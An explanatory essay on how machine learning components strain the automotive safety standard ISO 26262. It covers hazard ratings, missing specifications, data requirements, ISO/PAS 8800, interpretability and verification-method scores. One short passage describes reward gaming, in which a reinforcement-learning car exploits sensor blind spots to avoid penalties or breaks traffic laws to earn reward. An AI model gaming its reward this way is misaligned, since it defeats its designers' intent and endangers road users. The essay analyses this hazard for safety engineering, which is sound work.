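# Why machine learning components strain ISO 26262: the Salay–Czarnecki analysis and its successors

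## What ISO 26262 asks of software, and what the 2017 analysis examined

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 as the car industry's version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and issued a second edition in December 2018. Manufacturers adopt it voluntarily. It covers a system from first concept to decommissioning, and its Part 6 covers software. The committee intended it for software that people write, or generate from a design model, against a specification. Machine learning (ML) instead produces software through a training procedure that adjusts a model's parameters until the model fits a set of examples. Carmakers now rely on ML for tasks such as recognising pedestrians in a camera image.

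Most of the early argument about this mismatch appears in four texts. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, argued that a driver assistance system can cause harm even when nothing is broken, because its model of traffic is too simple, and that the new standard had no methods for dealing with this. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed separating the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions so that existing software safety methods could still be used. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where ML in particular strains the 2011 edition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every software process requirement in Part 6 and adapted or supplemented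 those that a trained model could not meet.

All four predate the second edition, which did little to make them outdated. The list of main changes in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) includes trucks, motorcycles and semiconductors, but does not mention machine learning. ISO had a third edition in working draft in March 2026. In a blog post, *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL expected that edition to be released no earlier than 2027 and to tailor Part 6 to ML.

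### From a hazard to an integrity level

Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it is not malfunctioning.

Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera shows a person in the road. One component, the pedestrian detector, receives each image and returns yes or no. Before anyone designs that component, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment for the whole vehicle. They list the ways a malfunction could hurt people, such as the brake staying off with a child in front of the car, or slamming on in fast traffic with a lorry close behind. They then pair each malfunction with driving situations and grade each pairing on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening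 or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, grades how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, grades how well the people involved could still avoid the harm.

A lookup table turns the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Hazards below A are rated QM, for quality management, which means ordinary good practice is enough. When all three classes are 1 or higher, the table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. A hazard that could kill can therefore be rated QM if the situation is rare enough and the driver can easily deal with it.

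The driver can make a large difference to a hazard's rating. The Volpe Center, a research arm of the US Department of Transportation, assessed automated lane centering for the road-safety regulator NHTSA. In one scenario, the system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car hits a rigid object beside the road. Severity and exposure are both at the top of their scales, so the rating depends on controllability. Volpe rated the hazard of too little steering ASIL B with a driver who watches the road and ASIL D with one who has stopped paying attention. Four of the study's five hazards moved from B to D with an inattentive driver, with no change to the electronics (the fifth was already at D). For cars that may have no steering wheel or pedals, the analysts found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability and assumed the worst class.

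### From the safety goal to the code

Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, for instance that the emergency brake must not activate without cause, and give the goal the same ASIL as the hazard. They then refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements, all of which inherit the ASIL.

Software development then follows the V model. On the left side of the V, the team turns software requirements into an architecture, the architecture into software units (the smallest components specified and tested separately), and the units into code, verifying at each step that the new level is faithful to the one above. On the right side, the team tests the units, then the integrated software, then the complete software against the safety requirements. The team uses this work to build the safety case, a documented argument that lists the hazards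 and goals, traces each goal through its refinements, and presents the verification and test results as evidence. An assessor should be able to start from a piece of code and find the hazard it helps to prevent. The team also has to argue in the safety case that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough.

Part 6 uses tables of methods to specify what counts as "adequate" work at each phase for each ASIL. The following table, from the 2011 edition, covers error handling in the software architecture.

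| Mechanism | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and the letter o means no recommendation for or against. At ASIL C, only graceful degradation is highly recommended, in which a system gives up some of its function in a controlled way instead of failing outright. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. For the emergency brake, this might mean two separately built pedestrian detectors and a planned response for when they disagree. Salay and colleagues count 75 methods in such tables, 34 of them for software units. Salay and Czarnecki count 83, and the difference matches the eight coding-guideline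 topics that their tally includes. Some methods, such as coding rules, prevent faults. Verification and testing find faults so that developers can repair them, and fault tolerance, which the table above covers, keeps the remaining ones from doing damage.

Salay and Czarnecki find a single principle behind the tables, which is that an adequate level of rigour in development reduces the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The standard doesn't require developers to measure how often the software fails. It does use failure rates for hardware because, as Spanfelner and colleagues explain, engineers have enough data to judge how far to trust those rates. Spanfelner and colleagues know of no comparable, commonly accepted data for functions based on probabilistic models.

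An ML component fits this arrangement badly. Salay and colleagues call a component programmed if its developers implemented it in a programming language, by hand or through a code generator, and an ML component if it is a trained model. A programmed pedestrian detector would consist of rules about shape, size and movement that a reviewer could read line by line. The ML version might be a neural network, a large set of numerical weights adjusted by training on labelled images. Its developers know that it will sometimes be wrong and have an estimate of its error rate, but that estimate carries only a statistical guarantee. Even an exact error rate would describe performance over infinitely many inputs, and the detector may do better or worse on the finite number that a real car meets. Part 6 does not call for such an estimate, and many of the methods it does call for can only be applied to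 code.

### Where the 2017 analysis found trouble

Salay and colleagues went through all ten parts of the 2011 edition and marked an area as affected wherever the standard deals with software components and an ML component ought to receive different treatment. Five areas came out, spread over the hazard analysis in Part 3 and software development in Part 6:

- the identification of hazards;
- faults and failure modes;
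- training sets, which cannot do the work of a complete specification;
- the level at which developers use ML, since one network trained end to end, from sensors to steering, leaves no stable components to assess;
- the required software methods, many of which make sense only for code.

Engineers in industry took a similar view. Drawing on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* that ISO 26262 is largely at odds with the nature of deep neural networks, the many-layered networks now common in image recognition. The workshops offer only limited support for this view, because the team also presented findings from the academic literature, which may have influenced the experts.

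### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, so its definition does not cover driver complacency. A driver whose car has steered itself for months may overestimate the system and stop watching the road. The standard classes this as reasonably foreseeable misuse and requires manufacturers to mitigate it. Salay and colleagues think that category is too simple. Automation also erodes drivers' skill, which raises the risk without any malfunction, because drivers who misuse nothing may still respond badly when they have to intervene.

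The lane-centering study for NHTSA gives an idea of how far the existing method can account for driver complacency. Its analysts assigned a worse controllability class based on reports of drivers misusing partial automation, one study in which disengaged drivers needed about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that attention takes some ten seconds to return to the road. But they counted driver inattention only once some electronic failure had begun.

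Little of this is specific to machine learning. The research the 2017 paper cites on complacency and lost skill dates from 1997 and 2001. ML adds assistance good enough for people to rely on.

Reward gaming is specific to ML. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. If designers penalise a car for driving too close to others, it may learn to drive in a way that exploits a weakness in its sensors, so that they miss nearby cars and no penalty is applied. A car rewarded for arriving early may learn to break traffic laws. Salay and colleagues see no gap in the standard here, because the cause is a fault in the reward function and ISO 26262 already covers hazards caused by faults. That seems right as long as the designers have specified, separately from the reward, how the car should drive. Otherwise it would be hard to show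 that the reward is faulty. A typical pedestrian detector does not have this problem, because it learns from labelled images rather than from a reward.

They argue that ISO should address complacency by widening its definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and vehicles when nothing malfunctions. ISO should identify such cases, they say, by drawing on research into driver behaviour and human-robot interaction. Their proposal has some support in the standard, which notes that its definition applies only within its own scope and that the general meaning is a "potential source of harm".

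Five years earlier, Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted something broader. They wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to deal with insufficiencies that can cause accidents even when the implementation has no errors. In one of their cases, an airbag's designers had equated an accident with acceleration of a certain size in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. A German federal court ruled on the matter in 2009. They also describe a radar-based emergency brake that could mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car. Better sensors reduce such mistakes, but setting a detector to miss fewer pedestrians will still cause more braking when no pedestrian is there.

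ISO covers harm that arises without any malfunction in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Such harm can come from foreseeable misuse or from the limits of sensors and algorithms, including ML algorithms. The standard meets much of the 2017 advice, but it gave less help to people who build the software. The draft that Salay and Czarnecki discussed in 2018 relied on hazard analysis, the safety concept and tests of the whole vehicle, and had no software development requirements like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Someone developing a pedestrian detector could learn from it to treat poor detection in fog as a hazard, but would find no unit-level rules for building the detector. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has a clause on deriving safety requirements for AI systems, with a part on supervised learning.

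### New faults and a familiar failure

A fault is a defect inside a component, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace how faults lead to failures, using techniques such as failure mode effects analysis, in which they identify each way a part can fail and work out the consequences. Salay and colleagues asked whether ML introduces new types of fault or failure.

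The 2017 analysis concluded that machine learning introduces new kinds of faults, but cautioned that some faults listed in catalogues of neural-network faults only look new. For example, a neuron that randomly changes its connections while the car is running is an ordinary fault in the software that executes the network. Defects in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set have no counterpart in programmed code, and the paper recommends that the standard require fault-detection tools made for them. It cites one technique that traces misclassifications to bad training data and another for troubleshooting faults that arise between linked ML components.

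The 2017 analysis concludes that ISO 26262's existing recommendations on failure analysis apply unchanged to machine learning components. The faults it considers can only raise a component's error rate, where an error is an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of programmed software take the same form. Salay and Czarnecki repeated the comparison in 2018, observing that ordinary software also has an error rate because of its bugs.

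The claim holds at a coarse level of detail, but a working failure analysis needs to distinguish between kinds of incorrect output. In the study for NHTSA, analysts considered seven ways the calculation of steering torque could go wrong, including no value, too high a value, too low a value, and a value in the wrong direction. All seven are incorrect outputs, but they can lead to different hazards. Too high a value leads to excessive steering, which is rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver, while too low a value leads to insufficient steering, which is rated ASIL B with the same driver.

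This does not refute the 2017 paper, which had another purpose. The outputs of programmed software divide in the same way, so ML still adds no new kind of failure. But the division matters to anyone who wants to use an error rate as safety evidence. If the pedestrian detector misses somebody, the car may run that person over, whereas a false detection makes the car brake hard in front of the traffic behind. A single error rate counts both kinds of error together, so two detectors with the same rate can carry quite different risks.

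## Missing specifications and training data used as requirements

Engineers can call an output incorrect only if they know what the correct one would have been. For a pedestrian detector nobody has written that down in full, and Spanfelner and colleagues doubted in 2012 that anyone could. Salay and colleagues built their criticism of training sets on this point. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the V model, the team checks each level of the design against the level above, so the requirements have to be complete.
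2. No complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions separates images that show a pedestrian from images that don't.
3. Developers therefore train the detector on examples, but a finite set of examples settles the correct output only for the examples in it.
4. So nobody can trace the detector's behaviour on other images back to the requirements and the hazards behind them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about pedestrians. A dictionary can define a pedestrian as a person on foot, but the software receives a grid of pixels, and a programmer cannot work out from the definition which grids show a person. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that examples are needed for the rest. If so, ML may be the only way to implement some functions, which is why they want ISO to relax the demand for a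 complete specification in such cases.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that even a very large training set is not as good as a specification, because a specification constrains every input it covers, possibly infinitely many, including inputs that nobody has seen. Good results on the training set do not count as verification either, since the learning algorithm adjusts the model to fit that set.

The argument applies to only part of the chain of requirements from hazard to software. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement, though an abstract one, and that it can be traced directly to the hazard of running somebody over. At the other end of the chain, engineers can write detailed requirements for the training and test data and check the data against them. The missing requirements are the ones in between, which in a programmed detector would be rules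 for recognising a person.

### Requirements for the data

Koopman and Wagner described the same gap by saying that the training set is in effect the requirements and the rules the model learns are the design. They argued that writing requirements for data collection would not close the gap, because somebody would still have to specify everything the data should contain.

Salay and Czarnecki think data requirements can partly replace the missing specification. The data must cover the range of possible inputs and include more examples of the riskier ones, so that the model makes fewer errors on those. They plan the data with a method from software testing. An engineer lists characteristics of the input, such as lighting, weather and posture, divides each into classes, and picks examples from different combinations of classes.

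Specifying training data is easier than specifying a pedestrian. An engineer can ask for five thousand images of people in the rain at night without explaining what a person looks like, because the labellers already know. But the engineer can measure coverage only against the list of requested data. If nobody thought to list wheelchair users, a data set can reach full coverage without containing any. Koopman and Wagner's objection therefore still applies to the list.

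The engineer also cannot keep adding characteristics to the list, because ten characteristics with four classes each already give more than a million combinations. Salay and colleagues accept that, because of this "curse of dimensionality", better training data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL. They want the standard to require fault tolerance as well, such as redundant detectors with different models and training sets.

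### The decision gate and partial specifications

Before any of this, Salay and Czarnecki add a decision gate to Part 6. If a programmed component can acceptably meet a safety requirement, the team must program it instead of using ML. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" calls for ML, but ordinary software can meet "detect obstacles within 10 meters" using lidar (a laser distance sensor) or radar. A car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians, so it would need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles only in special cases, such as when it has to hit one of two obstacles.

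With the stricter requirement, the car might brake hard for a drinks can, like the radar brake that Spanfelner and colleagues described. To prevent this, the team would have to specify which obstacles matter, which brings back the categories that are hard to define. Salay and Czarnecki allow the stricter requirement only where the car still works acceptably with it, which rules out many uses in fast traffic.

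For functions that need ML, Salay and Czarnecki rewrote requirement 6.4.1, on software safety requirements, so that the team must write requirements for the data set and define the strongest partial specification it can. A partial specification is a formal condition that every correct input-output pair must meet, but that does not fix the output for every input. The strongest one leaves as little as possible to be determined by ML. Only outputs that affect safety need to be covered. If a detector draws a box around an object and also names it, but the brakes depend only on the box, the team can leave out the naming.

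In the table below, x is an image, F(x) is the detector's answer (yes or no), and the arrow means "implies". Each formula has to hold for every x.

| Type of condition | Formula | Example from Salay and Czarnecki |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition C | C(x) ⇒ F(x) = yes | A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected |
| Necessary condition C | F(x) = yes ⇒ C(x) | An object less than 8 feet tall |
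| Invariant g | F(g(x)) = F(x) | Moving the image content one pixel to the right |

Anything that fails a necessary condition cannot be a pedestrian. Developers can use all three to check or generate training data, guide training and test the finished model. They can also check the model's outputs against them while the car is driving.

None of the three examples holds without exception. A shop-window mannequin meets the sufficient condition. The height limit of 8 feet (2.44 metres), which was 9 feet in the 2017 paper, fails on a rider whose horse stands 1.6 metres at the shoulder, because together they reach about 2.5 metres. A rider may not count as a pedestrian, but the car must still avoid hitting one, and a filter that discards tall objects would discard both horse and rider. A camera-based height estimate is also proportional to the estimated distance, so overestimating the distance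 by 25% can make a two-metre person measure 2.5 metres. The rule can therefore exclude real people, while it lets through dogs, bollards and most cars. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that their two conditions hold with high likelihood, which makes the guarantee statistical rather than formal.

The invariant fails for a different reason. If a one-pixel shift must never change the detector's answer, then thousands of successive shifts must not change it either. Enough shifts move the whole picture out of the frame, so the detector would have to give every image the answer it gives a blank one. A precondition that the person stays in view solves this, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

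The sufficient condition has a deeper flaw, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The condition defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, but programmers have no complete rule for finding a leg in a grid of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a specification language closer to the image, such as a deformable part model, which represents a body as connected parts that can shift against each other. Developers still train part of such a model on examples, but Salay and Czarnecki count it as a specification because people can read it. This gives an assessor something to inspect, but the specification now depends partly on the examples it was supposed to supplement.

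Conditions on height or pixel shifts largely avoid the grounding problem, because a sensor can measure height and a short program can shift an image. The problem remains for other invariants. For example, falling snow should not change the detector's output, but Salay and Czarnecki use another trained network to add snow to an image.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on ML but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

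The document defines an AI model as something that draws inferences from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, welcome this definition because it excludes software that only follows predefined rules. The definition also treats incomplete specifications, which ISO 26262 could not accommodate, as normal.

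In the introduction, ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed process or product requirements. The document gives principles for building each project's safety argument, rather than method tables like those in Part 6. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for ML, as Salay and Czarnecki did in 2018.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain how ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to a vehicle function that uses AI. ISO 26262 still governs the function as a whole and its non-AI parts, including ordinary code that prepares data for a model. ISO/PAS 8800 governs the AI system and the trained models inside it. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address poor performance without a malfunction. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as AI that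 optimises an engine. It does not cover hazard analysis, which is done at the vehicle level.

### From safety requirements to data requirements

Under clause 9, the team starts from the safety requirements assigned to the AI system at the vehicle level. It also uses a definition of the expected inputs, a list of desirable properties such as robustness, the results of safety analysis, and weaknesses found in operation.

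At the chipmaker Qualcomm, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, worked through an example. A car offers hands-off driving on motorways only, and a perception module may mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway. Their hazard analysis gives this a QM rating, but an analysis under ISO 21448 still finds a risk that needs attention. They begin with a requirement to confirm the car's location by several kinds of sensor, and derive more specific ones:

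- the module's accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres;
- the module must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours;
- the module must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and a score below 0.80 must trigger a driver alert and a controlled slowdown within 100 milliseconds.

These requirements limit how often the module may be wrong and under which conditions, so the team no longer needs a complete definition of what a motorway looks like. But the limits need a justification. Abbaspour and colleagues offer theirs as a proof of concept, and the two reliability figures are inconsistent. If each score counts as a classification, five scores a second make 180,000 classifications in ten hours, of which the 99% figure allows 1,800 errors and the other figure allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues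 propose tightening the requirements until tests meet a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres.

Clause 11 applies a V model to data. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), the team first writes requirements for the data set, then designs it, and then collects and labels the data. The team verifies that the result meets the requirements, validates that it serves its purpose, and maintains it while the cars are on the road. Throughout, the team considers properties such as completeness and independence. If a car will drive at night, a data set without night images is incomplete. Independence fails if neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training and the test set, because the model is then tested on near-copies of images it was trained on. The paper cites a study of two driving data sets,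 nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test data often cover the same places. Measured performance dropped significantly when the researchers used separate locations for training and testing.

The clause also calls for a safety analysis of the data set, in which the team looks for gaps that could lead to harm. This partly answers Koopman and Wagner because it ties the list of required data to hazards, though somebody still has to think of the hazardous scenarios. Nolte and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a pedestrian is about to step out between parked cars. The team finds that nobody specified hidden areas as part of the car's surroundings, so it requires the training data to contain labelled hidden areas.

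### A battery as a test case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tested the combination of standards on software that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases go into thermal runaway. In their design, a neural network estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. A simpler monitor without AI reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The network must still meet some safety requirements for any failure that the monitor cannot catch.

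A battery's charge has an exact physical meaning, so a network that estimates it does not share the pedestrian detector's specification problem. Programmed estimators also exist, and Salay and Czarnecki's decision gate might well have ruled out the network. Developers use ML because it handles a battery's complex, nonlinear behaviour better.

The team corrupted the inputs of an existing network, in which each input value is a 64-bit number. In each run they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle, covering 62 of the 64 bits across the runs. They compared the network's estimates with those it made from clean data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least, so judging the faults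 only by the size of the distortion would have been misleading.

The experiment covers a small part of what a safety case would need. The team tested the network without its monitor and left the monitor's effectiveness to future work. The data came from discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. Skoglund and colleagues list the quality of the training data and its validity over time as concerns specific to AI, but they tested neither. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the data set life cycle works.

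### Who sets the component's target?

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. That system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the team has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. Werling and colleagues find that those two standards do not explain how to do this at Level 3 and above. The gap matters less at lower levels, because an attentive driver can correct many errors and the team can test the vehicle as a whole.

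They illustrate how component failures relate to vehicle failures with three sensors, any two of which can trigger the brakes. Suppose the sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, the combined system misses about 11 pedestrians in a million. Supporting the same figure by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. However, the smaller number of tests is enough only if the sensors fail independently, and a downpour that blinds two at once would make the estimate far too optimistic.

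Nolte and colleagues likewise find that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the vehicle's safety down to the AI but provides no method for it. They don't attribute this entirely to AI, because researchers are still working out how to measure the safety of automated driving, however the system is built. If a team specifies error limits instead of definitions, it doesn't need a complete description of a pedestrian, but it has to show how many missed pedestrians are acceptable and why.

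*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800's methods for large language models in cars are incomplete, with only a few short sections on value alignment (making a model act in line with human values). A carmaker that buys a language model also did not choose its training data, so it can hardly apply the data set life cycle to that data.

ISO now lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. In March 2026 it registered a planned International Standard on general requirements, listed in the catalogue of DPS, Albania's standards body, as *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*. According to the German standards body DIN, work began that June on two technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The report on metrics would be a natural place for a method of deriving component error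 rates from a vehicle's acceptable risk.

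## Opaque models and the verification methods that do not fit them

After a team sets an acceptable error rate for its pedestrian detector, it still has to show an assessor that the detector works as intended. For programmed software, much of that evidence comes from people reading the code, but they can learn almost nothing from reading a neural network's weights. Salay and colleagues call this problem non-transparency, meaning that the model's knowledge is encoded in a form people find hard to interpret.

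Some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. One built for weather forecasting might have nodes for temperature and type of precipitation, and a meteorologist can check whether the links between them make sense. A neural network for images may have hundreds of millions of unnamed weights. More expressive models are usually harder to interpret, so a team that insists on an interpretable model may lose accuracy. Salay and Czarnecki would require the team to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. For recognising people in images, the justification will often be that nothing simpler works well enough.

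### Reading the model and explaining its answers

Part 6 lists walk-throughs and inspections among its verification methods. In both, people read through the software looking for mistakes, so they must be able to follow it. Salay and Czarnecki point out that reviewers could check a readable pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like and reviewers would therefore recognise bad logic. A readable model would make up for some of the missing specification.

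Test results are also harder to interpret when nobody can read the model. Suppose the images with pedestrians in a team's dataset happen to be brighter on average. A detector that relies on average brightness could pass its tests and then fail on a road where the pattern does not hold. Salay and Czarnecki treat a test passed for the wrong reason as a form of unintended functionality, which unit testing is meant to rule out. They add requirements to check why each test passed or failed and to show that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output.

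To meet either requirement, the team needs a way to find out why the model produced its outputs. It can extract a decision tree that approximates the whole network. It can also examine one output at a time, for instance with a heat map of the pixels that mattered most or LIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed. An expert can then judge whether the detector responded to the person or to the pavement.

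Some systems explain an answer in words, such as "pedestrian, because it has two legs and stands upright". Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe the model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which are learned descriptions of how a person might defend the same answer. A system that has learned to write justifications could give the explanation above even if the detector had reacted to brightness. Salay and Czarnecki therefore accept only introspective explanations as safety evidence.

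The distinction is hard to apply in practice. An extracted decision tree approximates the network and may differ from it on the images that matter. A heat map shows which parts of the image the network relied on, but not how it used them. Before using either in a safety case, the team would have to show that the explanation is faithful to the model, and Salay and Czarnecki propose no test for that.

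### How many of the methods still apply

Salay and colleagues assumed that a car would use ML only inside software units, with ordinary code connecting them. They sorted the standard's 34 techniques for software units into three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Applies without change | Analysis of boundary values, error guessing, fault injection |
| Adaptable | Applies after some modification | Walk-through |
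| Inapplicable | Makes sense only for code | No multiple use of variable names |

Most of the usable techniques are black-box, which means they deal only with inputs and outputs. Fault injection is an exception, because the tester has to break links inside the network or change its weights at random.

About 40% of the 34 techniques are inapplicable to ML. Ten of the 34 are design rules, such as avoiding global variables and recursion, which Salay and Czarnecki found a poor fit for ML. These ten make up 29% of the total, so they probably account for most of the inapplicable techniques.

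The 40% figure partly reflects the kind of programming the committee had in mind. Many of the rules are designed for imperative languages such as C, in which a program is a sequence of commands. Salay and colleagues note that this also makes it hard to use functional or logic programming, which are mature and unrelated to ML. When a model has no variables to name, losing a rule about variable names is harmful only because nothing replaces the clarity the rule was meant to provide.

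Many of the techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends are directly usable for ML, but most of these are highly recommended only at the lower ASILs. The overall percentages therefore make the techniques look more applicable to ML than they are for a high-ASIL system such as an emergency brake.

### The 2018 score

Salay and Czarnecki then asked how much of Part 6's verification and testing would remain if developers lacked either a specification or a readable implementation. They calculated a score for each ASIL, written a:

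S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of one type, such as all testing methods. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. R(m, a) is 2 if the method is highly recommended at ASIL a, 1 if it is recommended, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of recommended methods that remain usable, with highly recommended ones counting double.

As a hypothetical example using the earlier table of error-handling mechanisms, suppose that independent parallel redundancy were unavailable for ML, although in fact it is available. At ASIL A, redundancy has no recommendation in the table, so the score stays at 3/3, or 1. At ASIL D, the four weights are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and removing redundancy, which has a weight of 2, lowers the score to 4/6, or about 0.67.

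These are the actual results, averaged over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but the implementation is interpretable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but the implementation is not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

About half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods cannot be used without a specification. Lack of interpretability rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but hardly affects testing, because a tester with a specification can compare outputs with expected outputs without examining the model's internals.

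A neural pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation, and the table has no row for that case. Lacking both cannot make more methods usable than lacking one, so the detector's scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Partial specifications would recover some of the loss.

The scores measure how much of Part 6 a team could still follow, not how safe the result would be. Two highly recommended methods count equally even if one finds ten times as many faults as the other. C(m) also has to be 0 or 1, although a method such as requirements-based testing can work for the behaviour that a partial specification covers. A score of 0.97 for testing therefore does not mean that tests of an unreadable model are 97% as informative as tests of ordinary code.

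### Failed tests and structural coverage

Under requirement 9.4.3 of Part 6, unit tests must demonstrate, among other things, that a unit has its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failed test is serious at every ASIL and needs careful assessment. But an ML component typically fails some of its tests.

The standard accepts a small rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them. Software is different because a programmer who knows that an input produces an error can correct the code. The developers of a detector can add an image of a missed pedestrian to the training set and retrain, but they can then no longer use that image as an independent test. Retraining may also produce a quite different model, even from nearly the same data. Salay and colleagues call this instability, and warn that it makes models hard to debug and parts of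 an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse.

Participants in the Swedish workshops that Borg and colleagues organised raised the open question of whether to treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical targets for hardware. The analogy is imperfect because a worn part fails at an unpredictable moment, while a network with fixed weights will normally make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. A second copy of the network would make that mistake too, so adding one gives no protection against it. The randomness lies in which images the car encounters, which depends on where and when people drive it.

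Salay and Czarnecki instead want the team to set a maximum error rate based on the safety requirements and their ASIL, and to use fault tolerance where training cannot meet that limit. That would allow a detector to fail some tests. But they give no formula for turning an ASIL into an error rate. Werling and colleagues later found a similar gap between vehicle-level risk and component targets.

Part 6 also requires the team to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of statements the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of branches they take at decision points. A third metric, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Low coverage means that some code has never run and might do something unintended. This check is nearly useless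 for a neural network, because the program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can exercise most of the code.

### Three proposed replies

Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO should specify the intent and maturity of techniques instead of their details. For example, the rule against reusing variable names is meant to make code clear so that people notice bugs. The standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose them, which would remove the bias towards languages like C. ISO/PAS 8800 later took a similar approach by giving principles instead of method tables. But such a requirement depends on there being accepted techniques, and when Salay and Czarnecki looked in 2018 for ML design principles that would achieve properties such as simplicity and readability, they found none that were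 generally accepted and documented. Until some exist, assessors have to decide case by case whether a technique is good enough, and they may well disagree.

For structural coverage, Salay and Czarnecki point to neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that become active in at least one test. It is only weakly analogous to statement coverage. Running a statement for the first time may expose a fault in it, but a neuron usually contributes to many different answers in combination with thousands of others, so activating it once does little to show that those combinations work. A team could also raise the figure by feeding the network images that no camera would produce. Salay and Czarnecki guard against this by requiring that any tests added for coverage also meet the data set requirements.

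Formal property checking offers stronger evidence where it works. A solver takes the trained network and a precisely stated property and tries to prove that the property holds for all inputs in a given range, or to find an input that violates it. Salay and Czarnecki cite a solver by Katz and colleagues that checks properties of deep neural networks. A proof covers even the untested inputs in that range, but it is only as good as the property, and a pedestrian detector has only partial, imperfect specifications. The team must also repeat the proof whenever it retrains the network.

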